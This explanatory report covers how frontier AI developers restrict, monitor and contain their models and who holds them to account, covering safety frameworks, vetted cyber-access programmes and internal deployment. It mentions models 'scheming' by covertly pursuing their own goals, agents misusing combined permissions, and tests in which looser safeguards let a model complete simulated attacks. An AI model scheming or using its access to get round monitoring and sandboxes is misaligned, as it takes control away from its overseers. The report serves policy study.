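# How Private Developers Contain Frontier AI Systems, and Who Holds Them to Account

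## What is a containment protocol, and which companies run one?

A handful of private companies train the world's most capable AI models, and each largely decides for itself who may use them, how to isolate them and when to shut them down. On 7 April 2026, the American developer Anthropic announced that it would not offer its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own, which was the main reason for withholding it, according to Anthropic's technical report on the model, *System Card* (2026). The company instead gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, as it set out in *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic's terms limited them to cybersecurity work.

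### The basic terms

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. Writers differ on whether danger belongs in the definition. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) reserves the term for highly capable general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. It stresses "could" because many of the precautions it proposes apply before anyone knows what a new model can do. The voluntary commitments that companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), instead cover general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. That test is easier to apply, but a model that meets it one year may not meet it the next.

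At the end of training, a company has a set of weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The model becomes an agent when the developer connects it to tools such as code execution or web access and lets it carry out a task over many steps.

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help, chiefly training it to refuse and filtering its inputs and outputs. They are separate from the model's underlying abilities. While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic also had a "helpful only" version without safeguards and ran some of its danger tests on that version.

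Two stages of use come before general sale. During internal deployment, only the company that built the working model uses it. Restricted release opens it to outside users whom the developer or a government has approved. Mythos Preview went through both stages. Anthropic's staff had an early version from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement.

### Three dangers and four kinds of limit

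A containment protocol is all the rules and technical measures a developer uses to control who may use a model, what the model can access and when it must stop. Companies publish parts of it under names such as "safety framework", "system card" or "usage policy".

A containment protocol has to deal with three dangers. Customers or the company's own employees may misuse the model, someone may steal it, or the model itself, running as an agent, may pursue a goal that nobody intended. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 essay from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, argues that all three can arise before any customer has used the model. Cars can be crash-tested just before sale because their main risk falls on the people who buy and use them. A powerful model is more like a dangerous pathogen in a laboratory, because merely possessing it puts outsiders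 at risk. METR does not dismiss tests before release, but argues that they come too late to address theft, misuse by insiders and anything the model does during training.

The most visible part of a protocol is its limits on outside users. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a collection of excerpts from twelve companies' policies, describes several, including refusal training, automated filters, identity checks, account monitoring and phased release to trusted users. These guard against misuse by customers but do little about the other two dangers. They also depend on more than one company, since Anthropic's chosen partners can reach Mythos Preview through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as Anthropic's own.

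A second set of limits applies inside the company. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, identifies three features of internal deployment. The staff version may lack the filters that customers meet (lower safeguards), it may have access to the company's own code and computers (privileged access), and employees may use it for sensitive tasks such as AI research (privileged application). These features raise concerns about both misuse by staff and harmful actions by the model itself. Before Anthropic let its employees use Mythos Preview widely, it held a 24-hour review, its first of this kind, to gain some assurance that the model would not damage internal infrastructure.

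A containment protocol also covers the security of weights and test environments. Safeguards on a public service work only while the developer alone holds the weights, since a thief can run a stolen copy without the filters and retrain it not to refuse requests. METR points out that withdrawing a model from sale ends misuse through that channel, but the weights remain worth stealing even if the company halts all use and further training. The measures in METR's collection include isolated networks, hardware security tokens for staff, and a plan to physically limit how much data can leave the network that holds the weights of the most dangerous future models. Because a large model's weights are an enormous file, this limit would slow theft. How strong the protection must be depends on which thieves the company wants to stop. xAI describes its security as sufficient against "a motivated non-state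 actor", a description that does not cover foreign intelligence services.

Test environments must instead keep the model in. To learn whether a model can attack computer systems, testers have to let it try, so they give it a set of practice machines that should have no open route to the outside.

The last procedures are for stopping a model: closing customers' access, withdrawing it from staff, pausing the training run, or deleting the weights. Anthropic's policy in late 2025, since replaced, applied such measures in stages. If the company could not meet the required standard at once, it would try interim measures, such as blocking some responses. If those failed, it would replace the model with a weaker one and, if the failure was in security, delete the weights. A containment plan is a special procedure of this kind, which a developer writes in advance for restricting or shutting down a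 model that it finds acting against its operator.

### Frontier safety frameworks

Much of what outsiders know about these measures comes from frontier safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what protections each level of ability requires. A capability threshold is the level at which stronger protections become necessary. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, says these frameworks arose because conventional risk management may not be adequate for some of the risks that frontier models pose.

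METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first example that September under the name Responsible Scaling Policy. The British government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended the same approach, advising companies to set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific protections for each, and be ready to pause if those protections were not in place. In May 2024 sixteen organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Seoul commitments. They promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. If no measure could keep a risk below the threshold, they undertook "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

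OpenAI's framework, as it stood in December 2025, sets two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, for example. A model reaches "High" if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help towards making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if, for instance, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. At High, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys the model and suitable security while developing it. At Critical, it must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. It must halt further development until it has specified protections that would meet the Critical standard.

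The protocol then depends on the tests. If testers try only the finished version of a model, they may record a refusal and miss an ability that a determined user or a thief could still bring out. Several companies therefore promise to test versions that seldom refuse, with good tools and expert prompting, a practice called capability elicitation. It is the least common of the nine elements that METR found recurring across the twelve policies.

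| Element | What it covers | Policies that include it (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability that call for new protections | 9 |
| Weight security | Protection of the weights against theft | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | Safeguards and limits on access | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When to withhold or withdraw a model | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When to stop building a model | 8 |
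| Full capability elicitation | Tests that bring out a model's full ability | 7 |
| Timing of evaluations | When and how often to test | 9 |
| Accountability | Internal or external oversight of the policy | 12 |
| Updating | How and when the policy itself may change | 12 |

These counts make the policies look more alike than they are. METR, which originated the idea and so is not a detached observer, records whether a policy includes an element, not how strictly it binds the company. xAI gets its mark for halting deployment because it states figures. Its model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test, and must be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The second threshold may seem very low, but an outsider with access to the tests could check whether the company had met it. NVIDIA gets its mark for halting development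 for referring to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", a commitment that nobody could show the company had broken.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded twelve frameworks, was harsher on the same point. It found their commitments so vague that a reader can hardly predict what a company will do, judge whether its planned response is adequate, or tell afterwards whether it kept its word. A company that adopted the best practice of every competitor would score 54 per cent, three times the current median. At least one company already follows each of those practices, so the difficulty of the science does not fully explain the poor scores. Companies also revise their frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since 2023, five of them from 2026.

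### The companies at the frontier

The twelve companies with frameworks in METR's collection are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42. Several of these train models well short of the strongest. Four more organisations joined the sixteen that originally signed at Seoul, but not all signatories published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes an undated list of six that had not, among them Zhipu AI and the French company Mistral AI.

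The developers whose decisions matter most for containment are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, all of them American. They are few because the work is expensive. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that Anderljung and colleagues suggested using the amount of computation as a first way to spot models that might need regulation. It also takes researchers and engineers who know how to run training at that scale, and there are not many of them. A newcomer would need both, along with investors willing to pay for them before there is anything to sell.

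### What it would mean to hold them to account

The Seoul signatories promised to be "accountable", and under that heading they committed to develop and review internal governance frameworks and to assign roles, responsibilities and resources. Under a separate heading on transparency, they committed to explain "how, if at all," governments, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks. A company could keep both promises without giving anyone outside it the power to overrule it.

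Political science gives accountability a stricter meaning. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an auditor or a single superior. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens insisted on the last element because the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from providing information without commitment. Consequences can include fines, a forced resignation, public disgrace, or a veto that blocks or amends the decision.

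The definition excludes much of what passes for accountability. Publishing documents is not enough, because no particular body has to scrutinise them. Consulting the public beforehand is not enough either, because nobody judges the result.

Bovens was writing about public institutions in the European Union, and an AI company holds no public office. But the concept carries over without strain. His actor can be any individual or organisation, and his forum need not have delegated any power to the actor, as courts show. Whether the companies *owe* the public an account is a separate, moral question, which the definition cannot settle. What it can do is show whether an arrangement amounts to accountability at all, and for decisions about containment it yields four questions:

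1. Who decides?
2. To whom must the decision-maker give reasons?
3. Who can examine the facts?
4. Who can reverse the decision or punish the decision-maker?

Bovens sorted types of accountability with a different set of questions: to whom, by whom, about what, and why the actor feels obliged. The four questions used here follow the steps of the accountability relationship. The third matters more than it would for most public bodies, because a forum may learn little from questioning a company about a model's abilities if only the company can run the tests.

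The decision to withhold Mythos Preview is a first test case for these questions. Anthropic made the decision and explained its reasons at length in public, but not to a body entitled to reject them. Outside groups, including some government organisations, tested the model with access that Anthropic provided. The most telling evidence on the fourth question is a footnote in the system card, where Anthropic stated that the decision did not stem from the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company went further than its own rules required, and if it had instead sold the model to everyone, nobody could have used those rules to show that it was wrong.

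## Who outside the company may use the strongest models?

In April 2026 Anthropic let about fifty organisations use Claude Mythos Preview. By December a security researcher working alone could apply for a later Mythos model through an ordinary paid subscription, with a passport, a phone camera and a description of the work. Both times, Anthropic set the conditions and judged who met them. OpenAI has a similar programme for its own models.

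### From test to withdrawal

A restricted release starts with the developer testing its own model and interpreting the results. In August 2026, OpenAI thought that Astra, its next flagship model, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it did. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. That finding triggered the framework's strictest requirements.

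Two days later OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) calls "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed". The company restricted only the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). So a company can still sell a model that reaches the top level of its own danger scale, if it judges its safeguards good enough.

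The developer then has to choose its users. Anthropic invited the first Mythos partners, while OpenAI took applications and checked identities. Approved users accept special terms. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum* limits access to the customer's own staff and to authorised defensive work, and forbids sharing or reselling that access without written consent. If a customer breaks the terms and a third party claims damages, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, without the usual limits on liability.

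Anthropic monitors how members of its programme use the models. It normally requires them to let it retain their data, and it requires human review of whatever its automated systems flag. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service could not yet support that review, so Anthropic kept most Bedrock customers out. Some organisations are exempt from data retention and may still use the programme, which must leave Anthropic with less to examine if something goes wrong.

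The last step is to widen or withdraw access, and both companies reserve that decision for themselves. OpenAI may take any action it deems necessary "in its sole discretion", including suspension without a refund. Anthropic uses the same phrase but ties it to activity that violates its policies.

### One model, different safeguards

On 28 May, Anthropic said that it had made "swift progress" on safeguards and would release Mythos-class models widely within weeks, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reported. But on 2 June, the company said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for general release. A week later, it announced Claude Fable 5, its first public Mythos-class model.

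The way Fable 5 works makes these statements easier to reconcile. Cybersecurity is hard to filter because a defender checking whether a flaw is real and an attacker preparing to use it may type the same request. Anthropic had said that it needed safeguards that were both strong and precise, but Fable 5's seem to have been strong rather than precise. They blocked "dual-use" cyber work, which serves both attackers and defenders, and when a customer asked about certain topics in cybersecurity or biology, Anthropic passed the question to an older model, Opus 4.8. Fortune (2026) explained in June that Mythos 5 was the same model without some of those safeguards, reserved for approved organisations. The next versions kept this arrangement. Liu's *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* describes the two as identical apart from the safeguards, with separate verification programmes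 for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

The public is therefore already using the dangerous model, with filters in front of it. If the filters fail, a member of the public has roughly the same access as an approved organisation. The filters also stop honest professionals, because the software cannot tell from a request whether the person making it is honest, so the company vets people to decide whom to exempt.

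Anthropic tested how much the settings matter by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten multistage attack exercises, with five attempts at each, and changing only the safeguards. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that with the public safeguards, the filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With the settings for approved defensive users, they blocked 46 at some point and the other four succeeded. With the settings for approved "red teams", the specialists who attack a system with its owner's permission, they blocked none and the model completed 34. In these tests, one approval decision could therefore take the same model from no completed attacks to about two in three. Anthropic ran the tests itself on a small set of exercises, and they do not show how the filters fare against somebody determined to get round them.

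OpenAI found that removing the filters around the model was not enough for the most sensitive work, because it had also trained the model itself to refuse. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares how often different versions carried out advanced requests, such as linking several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's leading general model, complied 1.5 per cent of the time, and only 2.0 per cent with the filters off. OpenAI therefore trained a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which complied 95.0 per cent of the time. These figures measure compliance, not whether the attacks would have worked. OpenAI judged GPT-5.6-Cyber to be below its Critical threshold and launched it on 10 August, promising a system card "at a later date".

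Developers can also share a model's results without sharing the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest arrangement is direct access, where a malicious user can try to steer the model. From August, large business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code and receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but they could not give it instructions. Anthropic began working with security companies to build the model into their products on the same principle, and OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a comparable scheme. Sharing only the results looks like the most promising compromise, since a hospital mostly wants the fix and has no use for a working attack. But it adds another gatekeeper, because the hospital must now buy from a vendor that the developer has approved.

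### Project Glasswing and what replaced it

Most of the launch partners in Project Glasswing were very large organisations. Besides Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, they were Amazon Web Services, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, the Linux Foundation, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for them and the other participants, and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 for every million tokens (fragments of text) they sent to the model and $125 for every million it produced.

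On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It said it chose them based on the damage that an attack on their code could do, and estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The company said it had worked closely with existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government to prepare the expansion, but it did not publish a scoring method or name a body that had approved the list.

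On 6 October, Anthropic replaced invitations with applications by merging Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program. The programme had previously offered vetted professionals fewer blocks on the Opus and Sonnet models but had not covered Mythos. It now has three tiers, all of which include Mythos.

Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and checking whether a suspected flaw is real. Red Team Access adds authorised simulated attacks, and applicants need evidence such as a testing accreditation or public credit for a flaw they have found. Specialized Access, the widest tier, is for attack tests on systems whose failure could endanger lives or markets, such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks. New applicants for this tier had to prove that Red Team Access was not enough, and Anthropic examines each application together with the US government. Existing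 Glasswing members, including organisations Anthropic had invited in the spring, moved into it without fresh approval for the models they were already using.

### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added higher levels of access for people willing to prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In June the programme offered three kinds of access, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*: the general model GPT-5.5 with normal safeguards, the same model with looser safeguards for verified defenders, and a preview of a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for authorised attack work.

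In August OpenAI reorganised the higher levels under Daybreak, its cybersecurity brand. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, while Daybreak Red is for authorised attack testing and gives access to the specialised models. Individuals can apply for Blue if they are adults with an eligible paid plan, verify their identity and protect their account with a physical security key. Only organisations can apply for Red.

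OpenAI has widened access to Astra gradually. In the third week of November, it limited looser safeguards on Astra to Red customers and said it was working on extending them to Blue. By the end of the month, it had extended them to Blue users, but only inside organisations that already held Red approval. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra remained restricted to Red. GPT-6 Cyber, the most specialised model, required another approval in addition to Red. OpenAI states that a purchase or contract alone does not guarantee access.

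The table shows how the tiers stood at the start of December 2026, with the original Glasswing for comparison.

| Programme | Who is eligible | Who vets | What it unlocks | After a refusal | Stated role for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Project Glasswing, April to October | Organisations that Anthropic invited | Anthropic | Mythos models for defensive security work | No procedure described | US government, through consultation |
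| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Anthropic | Malware analysis, incident response, checking flaws | Reapply after seven days | None |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Anthropic | Authorised simulated attacks and exploit development | Reapply after seven days | None |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Anthropic with the US government | Attack tests on critical systems | Reapply after seven days | US government, in each review |
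| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | OpenAI | Fewer refusals on some general models | Recheck requirements and follow the notice | None |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | OpenAI | Fewer refusals on Astra; specialised cyber models | Recheck requirements and follow the notice | None |

### What a refused applicant can do

The last two columns matter most for accountability, but they contain little. An applicant Anthropic rejects can keep any lower tier it already has and reapply after a week, preferably with stronger evidence. OpenAI advises people who fail its verification to review the requirements and follow the instructions in the notice. Neither procedure provides a forum in Bovens's sense, because the company that rejected the applicant also judges the second attempt.

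Anthropic is more open than OpenAI about why it turns applicants down. The October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives several reasons. Anthropic may be unable to confirm who the applicant is, or the applicant's main business may not be defence. It considers the laws where the applicant operates, including the risk that somebody could compel the applicant to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. These reasons are understandable, though an applicant would struggle to contest a judgement about its country's laws. OpenAI's criteria include the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which could justify almost any decision.

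In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user reported having approved access for more than a month and then losing it through a fault that OpenAI acknowledged. OpenAI asked the user to verify again, and the result was "ineligible". Another user, in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, reported losing access after one day without an explanation. These are complaints from a few people, and OpenAI may have had reasons it could not share. They still illustrate the weakness of the arrangement, because users would have received much the same message whether OpenAI had excluded them rightly or wrongly.

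Delay may matter more than refusal, at least for large organisations. The December version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets a target of two days for decisions on Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, though high demand was slowing Red Team decisions. It sets no target for Specialized Access.

### Did defenders get a head start?

The main argument for restricting access is that it gives defenders a head start. In June, Anthropic expected that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months, and that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. If that is right, nobody can keep the ability to find flaws from attackers for good, but a developer can let defenders search first, so that they have repaired the worst flaws by the time attackers can find them.

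OpenAI's findings about Astra suggest that the forecast was reasonable, and perhaps slow, although OpenAI released its model with safeguards. The claim that defenders can use the interval is more doubtful.

Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws in their systems between April and July, and Anthropic found about 5,500 more by scanning open-source software up to October. More than 33,000 of the total were high or critical severity. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that the partners' figure came from only 33 organisations, so the true number could be at least five times higher. Booz Allen, a consultancy in the programme, reported that one analyst using Mythos Preview reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, a job that had previously taken a larger team several months, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出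 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

Repair has gone much more slowly. By October Punto Informatico counted just over 9,300 released patches, or about one for every 14 or 15 flaws. That ratio is rough, since one patch can fix several flaws and many of the flaws may be trivial. But Anthropic had already said in June that the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching what the models found. Finding a flaw gives no protection until it is fixed, so if the head start is measured in repairs, most of it was still unused after six months.

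It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from restricting the model. All these figures come from Anthropic or its partners, and there is no comparison group. They show that defenders can find flaws quickly with capable models, which would be equally true if attackers had the same models. Measuring the effect of the restriction would require knowing what attackers would have done with Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, which nobody can observe. It would be too generous to treat the number of flaws found as the number of attacks prevented.

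### Who waits, and who gains

Large companies dominated the first list of partners, which is defensible. When Microsoft or Apple repairs an operating system, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people who have never heard of Mythos. Starting with the most widely used code probably protected more people per licence than choosing partners by lottery would have.

The defence covers shared software, however, not the systems that a smaller organisation has built or configured itself. Anthropic acknowledged in June that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Fortune reported that about 200 firms had Mythos that month, perhaps one in a thousand of that number. The October tiers and the products that include Mythos did answer this objection, but they came half a year after the first partners had started.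 OpenAI has presented cyber defence as a task shared by public institutions, non-profits, researchers and businesses, and SecurityBrief UK reported that the company intended Trusted Access to reflect that range.

A harder objection is that developers have their own interests in who gets access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a way to control the models while making money from them. Security firms used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure. Now they also compete on access to models, and two AI companies help decide who gets it. Some of those decisions affect the AI companies' potential rivals or important business partners. For example, Amazon, Google and Microsoft were in the first Glasswing group, and all three sell access to Anthropic's models through their clouds.

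Both companies are open about their commercial interest, and both point to what they give away. Fortune (2026) reported when Astra's restrictions were announced that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical revenue stream and a priority for its new chief revenue officer. Anthropic followed its first $100 million in credits with a $35 million fund, also in credits, for securing open-source software. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for essential services around the world. These sums will help organisations that could not otherwise pay. But much of the money consists of the companies' own products, which cost them less than the list price and may win them long-term customers.

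None of this shows that either company has picked users for profit. Safety concerns alone might have led to the same choice of partners, and a company that cared only about sales would probably have widened access sooner. But outsiders cannot tell which motive drove the choices, because the applications, the refusals and the reasoning all stay inside the company. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, drawing on the public and private sectors, might be the ideal home for large cybersecurity projects of this kind in the medium term, but in December applicants were still applying to Anthropic.

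### Europe's place in the queue

European institutions had to negotiate for access. Anthropic said on 1 June that it would begin giving the European Union access to Mythos, after discussions with EU officials about the model's implications for cybersecurity, according to ChatAI's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos AI Cybersecurity Model Across 15 Countries*. A day later the Financial Times reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had received it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). By then the first partners had been using the model for at least eight weeks. That head start is a substantial part of the six-to-twelve-month window on which the argument rests.

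Anthropic says it intends to extend access much further and is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible in the US and abroad, but it does not control the pace alone. A US export-control order suspended Mythos 5 in June, and DW reported that the first organisations to regain access were American ones that operate or defend critical infrastructure. In December Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to verified US public-sector teams through an Amazon cloud region built for American government work. A European company that wants to run attack tests on a power grid with the fewest restrictions on the model must still pass a review by Anthropic and the US government, and its own government has no stated role in that review.

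## What limits apply to the models inside the company?

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had developed two successors to Claude Mythos 5 and that its own staff were making heavy use of the stronger one, Model 2, to write software and automate engineering work, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the company had no plans to release Model 2. Outsiders must pass Anthropic's vetting to use Mythos 5, but they could not apply for Model 2. Customers and applicants therefore never encountered the rules for the strongest model Anthropic had described.

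### How internal use differs from public use

The Apollo Research primer *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) predicted that companies would keep a growing number of systems for internal use only, possibly for as long as the systems were in service. A model that can do the work of AI researchers, the scarcest staff these companies have, may be worth more as a private advantage than as a product. According to the primer, internal use differs from public use in its lower safeguards, privileged access and privileged application.

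Companies that lower safeguards on internal models do so based on who is using them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that a company can accept more risk when it controls the environment and its users are employees, not anonymous customers. Some staff therefore work with "helpful-only" versions, which are more useful for research.

Privileged access concerns who can access the model and how much control they have over it. A customer types requests into a fixed interface that meters and logs them. An employee may be able to rewrite the model's standing instructions or change the tools connected to it, and other AI systems inside the company may also be able to use it. The model itself can also do more. Kwon and Casper's examples include reading the company's private code, writing to experimental code and launching training runs.

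Privileged application means giving the model work that the company would not hand to an outside service. AI research is the main case, but Kwon and Casper also mention business strategy and the analysis of detailed data on users' behaviour. Their comparison runs to six dimensions:

| Dimension | External deployment | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Refusal training, content filters, usage restrictions | Fewer safeguards, some "helpful-only" versions, more tools |
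| Access | Metered and logged, with limited permissions | Staff may change instructions and connections; models may call other models |
| Applications | Customer services with little access to sensitive data | AI research, strategy, analysis of user data |
| Visibility | User reports, outside researchers, press, competitors | Only what the company chooses to disclose |
| Boundaries | Separate versions that stay fairly stable | Continual retraining and links to other systems |
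| Accountability | Public scrutiny, which often leads to improvements | No external accountability |

The last row may be slightly too strong for late 2026, because Anthropic was by then publishing figures on its internal agents. But the company chose what to count and when to publish, so the row on visibility still holds. Kwon and Casper also give people who will never use an internal model a reason to care about internal use. When a company uses its best model for AI research, it affects what the company can sell next year and how soon.

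The argument for lighter limits on staff is reasonable for misuse, because a company knows its employees and can dismiss them, which it can't do with anonymous customers. But knowing the user doesn't help if the danger comes from the model itself. An agent with a goal that nobody intended can do more damage with write access to a company's code than in a customer's chat window. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions, is more likely to come from internal use than from external use.

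### The scale of internal use

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic's monitoring analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month, or roughly 1,000 a day for each agent at work.

Anthropic also estimated how much of its AI research these agents lead, using a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, a person gives a general instruction and supervises while the AI does most of the task. Anthropic put 26 per cent of its AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and none at AL5.

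The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes informal polls and interviews by METR in which staff who used the company's strongest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. People are poor judges of their own output, so the figure is weak evidence of how much more work they finished. But it does suggest that they would find the model hard to give up, which matters for any limit that depends on the company's willingness to switch it off.

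In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6 per cent of the computing power that Anthropic devoted to AI research, and 12 per cent of the portion used for research that AI itself carried out. Soni notes in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic considered these figures conservative, because when work advanced safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work.

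### Review before staff get the model

The first limit is a review before anyone in the company starts ordinary work with a new model. Anthropic held its first, a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, in February. By August its risk report had a section on a "pre-internal-deployment review process", so the review appears to have become a standing procedure.

Stix and colleagues had recommended stricter measures. They wanted companies to test models before any internal use for "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues goals of its own. They also proposed writing a system card at that stage and sharing the important parts with cleared staff and government agencies. Developers normally publish a system card when they release a model, so they might never publish one for a model like Model 2, which may never go on sale.

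A one-day review is long enough to run a battery of automated tests, but probably too short to learn how a model behaves over weeks of real work. A longer review delays research, and the pressure to shorten it grows as new models arrive more often. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October, according to METR's account in The Indian Express.

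It can also be hard to decide when an internal model has changed enough to count as a new one. Kwon and Casper point out that a product has customers who want it to stay the same, which forces the developer to release it in distinct versions. An internal system has no such customers, so its developers can retrain it, connect it to other systems and copy it into variants without reaching an obvious point for review. The company may learn little from a review in July about the model its staff are running in September, unless the rules specify which changes require a new review.

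### Which staff may use which version

Once a model has passed review, the company has to decide who can use it and in what form. Stix and colleagues propose tiers of access based on what each person's work requires, with security clearances if necessary. A biosecurity tester may need a version that answers questions about pathogens, while an engineer fixing a billing system does not. The Frontier Model Forum lists tiered access and staged deployment among the industry's common control methods. But its account covers both what its members are using and what they are still researching, so it does not establish that any particular company restricts its staff this way.

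Anthropic's August report describes a case in which such a distinction failed. The company had a setting, intended only for employees, that turned off the filters that block help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, those filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rated the model's answers. About 50,000 vetted contractors and 133 million chats passed through the platforms in that time, according to the Russian-language article *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026).

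The same setting also turned off logging, so the unfiltered traffic never reached the company's monitoring systems. After discovering the fault, Anthropic had a model, Claude Sonnet 5, search the stored transcripts. It flagged 1,197 as suspicious, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. The company read 62 closely and found no clear malicious use. This is reassuring, but it depends heavily on one model's ability to pick out the right chats from 133 million. Anthropic concluded that finding the fault made it more likely that there were other problems it did not know about.

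Most descriptions of internal deployment overlook people like the contractors, who were neither employees nor members of the public. The contractors had agreed to terms and passed a check, but the company could not supervise them as it does its own staff. The February risk report had not treated their platforms as a source of risk.

### What agents may reach

Agents, like staff, are usually given only the access their tasks require. An agent that summarises documents does not need permission to change them, and one that tests a program does not need the passwords of the engineer who started it. The usual tool is a sandbox, a closed computing environment from which the agent can reach only approved files and services. In its August report, Anthropic lists sandboxing for internal deployments alongside "blocking classifiers", automated filters that stop an action before it happens.

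But broad permissions are much of what makes an agent useful. An agent that has to ask before opening each file saves little time. Kwon and Casper argue that when a system can call other AI systems, modify the code those systems depend on and launch training runs, its permissions combine, and no single checkpoint captures the whole risk. Each step may be harmless and permitted on its own, so the company has to consider what an agent could do with all of its permissions together, and with those of every agent it can instruct.

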